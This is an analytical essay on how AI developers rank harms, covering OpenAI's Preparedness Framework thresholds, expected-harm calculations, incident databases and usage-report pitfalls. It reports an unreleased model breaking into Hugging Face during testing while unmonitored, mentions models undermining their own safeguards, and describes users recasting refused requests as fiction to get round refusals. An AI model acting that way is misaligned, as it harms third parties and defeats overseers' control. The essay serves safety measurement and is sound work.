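A threshold protects only against harms that someone has listed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. Requiring measurability is especially awkward because a danger can be real before anyone has a test for it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of "research categories", which includes a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI studies these further, and some can trigger extra safeguards, but none has its own capability threshold.

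OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* agrees that many aspects of persuasion need such solutions, but argues that society couldn't cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that the purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. Harmful manipulation then reappeared as a category in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, so the company's two documents differ on whether manipulation counts as catastrophic. In the 2026 document, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers monitoring after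 release to testing before it.

The severity threshold can exclude harms that add up to a large total. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 1,000 suicides in a year, each in a separate conversation. The total is twenty times the governance framework's figure of 50 deaths, but no single incident would reach that figure. Such harms would get attention only if they ranked high on the ordinary list. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below its severity threshold.

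Thresholds also fail if a developer underestimates its model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires stricter monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, and this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation required.

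In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because, it said, most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits its systems. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI based the designation on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and did not consider how many users would ask it to do so.

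More recently, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds that all developers would share. OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for them when combined with other evaluations. A general measure could trigger safeguards against dangers that nobody has named yet, but it would not help in deciding which of those dangers to work on.

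### Ranking the work

The rules so far rank harms, but a team also has to rank the things it could do about them. Suppose one quarter's work would remove 2% of the crisis harm or 60% of the spam harm. With the invented figures, these are 5,000 and 6,000 units, so spam is the better use of that quarter although crisis is 25 times the larger problem. In general, a team should compare

$$\frac{H\times r}{c}$$

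where r is the fraction of the harm that the work removes and c is its cost in staff time or money.

The comparison changes as the work proceeds. If each further quarter on spam removes 60% of what is left, the second removes only 2,400 units, while a second quarter on crisis removes 4,900. The best plan for a year is one quarter on spam and three on crisis, which removes about 20,700 units, compared with 19,400 for four quarters on crisis and 9,700 for four on spam.

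These figures count each reduction once, as if it lasted equally long in both clusters. Spammers may find a way around a new filter within two quarters, while better training for crisis conversations might last eight. The first quarter's work would then prevent 12,000 units of harm from spam and 40,000 from crisis conversations. A team that works against adversaries should estimate how long each fix will last, based partly on how long its earlier fixes lasted.

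The original choice between spam work and crisis work is also very close. Crisis work would remove more harm if crisis harm were above 300,000 instead of 250,000, a difference well within the typical error. In the random draws above, spam work removes more harm only about 56% of the time.

Work on the weapon request would prevent more harm than work on either spam or crisis. If the assistant currently refuses the request 99 times in 100, halving the failures removes 50,000 units of harm, more than twice what the best plan for spam and crisis achieves in a year. That conclusion depends entirely on a severity of 10 billion, which nobody can check.

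### Common harms and catastrophic harms

*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of 200 studies, describes a tension between severity and prevalence. Some of the studies focus on worst cases, even hypothetical ones, such as biological weapons, while others count small, common harms such as factual errors. Chen and colleagues consider both approaches valid. They suggest thresholds that vary by context, with zero tolerance for severe failures in critical applications and monitoring for moderate harms that occur regularly.

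People who would prioritize common harms object that a guess about a catastrophe's severity can outweigh any amount of evidence. If an analyst puts the weapon's severity at 100 billion instead of 10 billion, its expected harm rises to a million, four times that of crisis. No sample of conversations could prove the analyst wrong. A team could reasonably worry that the budget will go to whoever imagines the worst disaster, while people in distress, whose numbers the team can estimate, wait for help.

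Chen and colleagues add that sensational but rare harms often get more public attention than mundane ones, such as the loss of job skills. They also point out that a moderate harm can become serious at scale, as when millions of people receive subtly biased answers every day. Their own review gives little support to the idea that research has neglected everything but catastrophes, since about 60% of the papers dealt with direct problems in a model's output, such as bias, toxicity and factual errors. But that count doesn't cover company spending, and the review did not measure how often the harms occur.

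One argument for putting catastrophes first is that a team can't learn from them in time. If spam turns out to be worse than expected, the team can move staff to it next quarter, but if a weapon kills a large part of a city, any correction comes too late to prevent those deaths. A ranking based on counted cases gives such an event no weight until it has happened, and a long period without one is poor evidence that it won't happen. Leaving an uncertain estimate out of the ranking amounts to guessing zero.

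Both arguments are partly right, but they separate common harms from irreversible ones too sharply. Suicide is as irreversible as any other death, so the crisis cluster contains harm that is both countable and permanent. Other common harms can also be hard to undo, for example if a generation of pupils learns less than it should. The real disagreement is about the few extreme harms that have no record, and there are three replies meant to settle it.

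#### Caps on severity

A cap limits how much any single outcome can count. With a cap of 1 billion, the weapon's expected harm falls from 100,000 to 10,000 and it ties with spam. With a cap of 1.5 billion, it ties with relationships. The team's choice of cap therefore determines the weapon's rank. If a severity of 50,000 stands for one death, a cap of 1 billion also has the strange effect of counting a disaster with 200,000 deaths the same as one with 20,000.

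A better method is to pull each estimate towards a typical value, with a stronger pull on the less certain ones. On a logarithmic scale, the adjusted estimate is

$$\log \hat H = w\log H+(1-w)\log H_0,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where H₀ is the expected harm of a typical cluster, τ is the spread between clusters and σ is the error of the estimate, both as standard deviations of the logarithm. Suppose a typical cluster has an expected harm of 10,000 and the spread is a factor of 10. Crisis, with an error of a factor of 3, then falls from 250,000 to about 138,000. The weapon, with an error of a factor of 10, falls from 100,000 to about 32,000.

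This removes the reward for wild guesses without setting a maximum. But it assumes that the weapon request belongs to the same population as homework and spam, and its defenders would say that a mass-casualty weapon does not.

#### Fixed budget splits

A company could reserve, say, 30% of its safety staff for catastrophic risks and 70% for everything else. Neither group could then take staff from the other by raising its estimates of harm, and each could rank its own harms in units it trusts. But the percentages are arbitrary, and they may stay the same when the risks change, for instance after a model crosses a capability threshold.

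A team can test a split by working out what it implies about the estimates. Suppose the current guesses are that one more person would remove 1,000 units of harm on the ordinary list or 50,000 on the catastrophic list. If the company still keeps the split, it is acting as if the catastrophic figure were at least 50 times too high. That may be reasonable, since the figure is so speculative, but the company should be able to defend it. With this check, a fixed split seems more honest than a cap, because it is openly a decision about money and doesn't change the estimates.

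#### Paying for information first

A better estimate is worth buying only if it could change what the team does. The most it can be worth is the expected value of perfect information,

$$E\left[\max_a B_a\right]-\max_a E\left[B_a\right]$$

where B_a is the harm that option a would remove. The first term is the average result if the team learns the truth before it chooses, and the second is the result if it has to choose now.

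Suppose the crisis harm is equally likely to be 83,000, 250,000 or 750,000 units. A quarter's work that removes 2% of it would remove 1,667, 5,000 or 15,000 units, or about 7,200 on average. The spam work removes 6,000. Without more information, the team should choose the crisis work. If it knew the true figure, it would choose spam in the two lower cases and crisis in the highest, removing an average of (6,000 + 6,000 + 15,000)/3, or 9,000 units. Perfect information is therefore worth about 1,800 units. The team could spend up to a fifth of the quarter, or two and a half weeks, getting it and still remove more harm than by choosing without it. Reading a few thousand well-chosen conversations would take less time and could narrow the range considerably, though it wouldn't give the exact figure.

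Information can have little value even when uncertainty is enormous. Suppose the weapon's expected harm is equally likely to be 10,000, 100,000 or a million units, and a quarter's work would remove 10% of it. The average reduction is 37,000 units, far more than crisis work would achieve. Knowing the true figure would change the team's choice only in the lowest case, so perfect information is worth about 2,100 units, or three or four days of the quarter's work. Gathering information first is a good rule for choosing between spam and crisis, but a guessed catastrophe can still dominate the ranking.

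Usage data couldn't supply that information, but capability tests can supply some of it, because they measure how much help the model gives, which is part of d. If a model gives a novice no more help than the tools of 2021, its contribution to the weapon row is close to zero, whatever the severity. OpenAI's tests for this range from automated questions to laboratory studies with outside experts. The company treats any one test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

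## Checking a ranking against other evidence

A harm ranking depends mostly on one company's transcripts and one team's judgement, so an error in either can easily go unnoticed. Public records of harm are a useful test because the people who compile them start from an injury or a loss and work back to the AI system, while a cluster list starts from requests.

### Incidents that reached the public

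The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors don't rule on whether every allegation is true. They usually leave out wrong answers that nobody relied on, so the database contains far fewer trivial errors than a random sample of conversations would.

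The MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose ratings Giudici and colleagues analysed, adds severity scores to these records. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates its harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 types of harm, including psychological harm and child sexual exploitation, which were not among the original ten.

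The ratings are rough. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers separately rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31. The formula is

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference between the raters}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

so their squared differences were still 69% as large as chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low bar. A team can use the ratings to choose which incidents to read, but shouldn't copy them into s, the mean severity.

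In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for chatbot conversations among more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites. They kept a case only if it could harm the organisation running the chatbot and at least a large part of the exchange was public, which left 68 conversations. Misinformation was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of incidents. The main harm to the organisation was reputational damage in 87% of cases, legal liability in over 10%, and financial loss in two cases.

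This doesn't show that embarrassment is the most common harm from chatbots, because an incident that reaches the news nearly always embarrasses somebody. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public reports probably influenced the result. They also rated a case as highly severe if it got negative coverage in major international media, so publicity affected both which cases they found and how severely they rated them. And they counted harm to the organisation, not to the user. Even for organisations, the number of cases is a poor guide to the amount of harm. One of the two financial cases, a factual mistake by Google's Bard in a promotional video, contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company.

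The 68 conversations are probably more useful for testing a team's own classifiers. Le Jeune and colleagues ran ten moderation systems on them and on copies with the bad answers corrected. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 8 of the 68 and wrongly flagged none of the corrected copies. GPT-4o, given a description of the ten kinds of hazard, caught 61 and wrongly flagged about 8% of the copies. Part of the difference is that ordinary moderation tools can't check facts. Still, a team whose classifier misses most of these well-known failures has reason to doubt the rates in its ranking.

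### Why incidents and clusters disagree

The number of recorded incidents of one kind is roughly

$$C = E\times h\times v$$

where E is exposure (how often people are in a position to be harmed), h is the number of harmful cases per exposure, and v is the chance that a case gets into the database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts mix all three.

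For example, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. If exposure tripled and v stayed the same, the harm per exposure fell by almost half. If journalists became more interested in AI, the harm may not have changed.

A case must pass six steps to be counted in v. Someone must notice the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. A database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. The chances of passing each step multiply, so a kind of harm with an 80% chance at each step reaches the database 26% of the time, while one with a 50% chance at each step gets there 1.6% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers to be the most likely to reach the database, and slow harm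 to people with few resources to be the least likely.

Usage data has the opposite bias, since it over-represents whatever is common. Counts from the two sources can differ greatly. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025, chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with American users. They found 12 matching entries for that year in the AI Incident Database, only six of which described individual people. The estimate of 4 million is probably too high, because it applies failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones. Even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still be more than 6,000 such conversations for each database entry about an individual. Most of these conversations presumably didn't lead to an injury that a newspaper could report.

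#### A harm in the incidents but not in the clusters

The comparison is most informative when a harm is prominent among incidents but absent from the clusters. Deepfake fraud could easily produce this pattern. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) describes an analysis of 346 incidents from 2025, of which 179 involved faked voices, video or images. The team behind a text assistant might see this and find no cluster about fraud in its own data.

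The simplest explanation is that the fraudsters used other products. Tools that generate video, voice or images account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and a text assistant can't clone a voice. The team should therefore repeat the comparison using only incidents that involve products like its own.

But a text assistant could also have written the script for the call. A request for "a message from a daughter who has lost her phone" looks innocent and would probably join a cluster of family messages. The team can write a dozen plausible versions of such a request, run them through its clustering system and see which clusters they join. The real requests might also come from accounts that the analysis excludes, or form a cluster too small to meet the aggregation threshold. In either case, running a screening classifier on all traffic would help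 find them.

Finally, the incidents may be prominent because of how people collected them. Atherton (2026) explains that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a concentrated set from Kosovo, and that some came from working through older reports. A sudden cluster of similar incidents can therefore come from an editor's project rather than a new danger.

The ranking needs correcting if the requests are disguised or excluded, but not if the fraudsters used a different product. Ranking harms by number of incidents would also repeat the original mistake. In the analysis that Voice&Data describes, only 37 incidents involved violent or unsafe content, but these had some of the most severe consequences.

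If a harm ranks high but rarely appears in incident records, that is much weaker evidence of an error in the ranking. The MIT ratings apply to single incidents, so they miss harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The gradual loss of judgement that Sharma and colleagues studied would rarely appear in incident records either. Incident records are therefore a good reason to add a harm or move it up the list, but rarely a good reason to move one down.

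### When the model changes and the share doesn't

A ranking also goes out of date. Suppose a cluster makes up a steady 0.1% of a million conversations, and harms have a mean severity of 1,000. The company then releases a more capable model, which raises q, the chance that a conversation leads to harm, from 0.1% to 1%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
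| Chance of harm (q) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful cases | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The expected harm is ten times as high, but the cluster's place in the usage report is the same. If the new model also doubled the severity, perhaps because it can act on a whole company's systems instead of one computer, the expected harm would be twenty times as high.

A rise like this is plausible in cybersecurity, now that Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in that area. A user who asks such a model to break into a network may get far more help than the same request would have gotten a year earlier.

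However, greater capability doesn't necessarily raise q, because q also depends on a, the chance that the assistant gives a damaging response. If d, the rise in the chance of harm, becomes ten times as large and better safeguards cut a from 10% to 1%, q stays the same. The team has to measure both a and d again for each new model, and whenever a model gets new tools or different safeguards. It should also calculate q separately for each model. If half of a cluster's traffic has moved to the new model in the example above, the average q is 0.55%, which isn't accurate for either model.

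The chance of harm can also fall while the share stays flat. In their estimate for self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues assume that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week throughout 2024 and 2025. They estimate that about 60% of answers were bad until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October. In this estimate, the number of relevant conversations tripled between the two years and the harm per conversation fell by almost half, so total harm rose by a factor of about 1.7. The inputs are uncertain, and in their simulation the probability that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell is only 59%.

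The yearly totals also don't show that weekly harm rose and then fell. With the same assumptions, the 34 million American users in January 2024 would have had about 34 million × 0.15% × 60%, or 31,000, bad conversations a week. The 243 million users in December 2025 would have had 243 million × 0.15% × 8%, or 29,000. Weekly harm was back to about its earlier level with seven times as many users, even though the 2025 total was well above the 2024 total. Mengesha and colleagues note that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. A team that ranks harms once a year would have the same problem.

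### When a cluster's share falls

Suppose a team trains its model to refuse the requests in a cluster, and the cluster's share drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. This does not necessarily mean the training prevented 90% of the harm, because the drop could have several other explanations.

A cluster's share may fall because other uses have grown. If total traffic doubles and the cluster stays the same size, its share halves. The team should therefore look at the number of conversations as well as the share.

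Users may also have changed their wording. Someone who gets a refusal can ask for a story in which a chemist explains the same procedure, and the new conversation will probably end up in a cluster about fiction. A sudden, large increase in fiction requests from the same accounts is a warning sign. A classifier that judges what an answer would enable someone to do is more likely to catch these conversations than one that looks for particular phrases.

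It is harder to tell whether people have moved to another service. If they have, harm from the company's own service falls, but total harm may stay the same, or rise if the other service has weaker safeguards. Ordinary users might say in a survey where they went, but criminals probably won't. Outside data doesn't help much with criminals either. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, noting that attackers declare nothing and that failed attacks go unreported.

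The people who leave may also be the ones who were unlikely to do harm. Suppose the cluster had 1,000 conversations, 900 from curious people with almost no chance of causing harm and 100 from determined people with a 1% chance, which gives one harmful case on average. If refusals drive away only the curious people, the cluster's share of usage falls by 90% and q, the average chance of harm per conversation, rises from 0.1% to 1%, but the expected number of harmful cases is still one.

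Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "concentrating" when fewer people are exposed and the harm per exposure rises, and they recommend investigating why the harm is intensifying. In this example, the average rose only because the low-risk users left, and the harm hasn't intensified for anyone.

The best test of a safeguard is to introduce it for a random half of accounts and compare the number of harmful conversations in both halves, using the same classifier. Growth in traffic affects both halves equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. Users can still fool the classifier by rewording their requests, and the test doesn't measure what people do on other services. It is also unsuitable for the most dangerous requests, because no responsible team would withhold a safeguard from half its users to get a cleaner measurement.

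### Questions for a published usage report

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that anyone who counts harms should state who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event counts, and over what period. Most usage reports give only some of this. A reader who wants to use one to rank harms should ask:

- **What is the unit?** A percentage of conversations can't be compared directly with a percentage of messages, users or tool calls.
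- **Which accounts are missing?** The published Clio results, for example, leave out business customers.
- **How small can a cluster be?** If the report doesn't give the minimum size, the absence of a topic means very little.
- **What are the error rates?** They should come from tests on rare and harmful conversations as well as ordinary ones.
- **What does each level of the severity scale mean?** An average score isn't enough.
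- **What do the authors claim the shares show?** A share can support a claim about what people ask for, but not a claim about risk.
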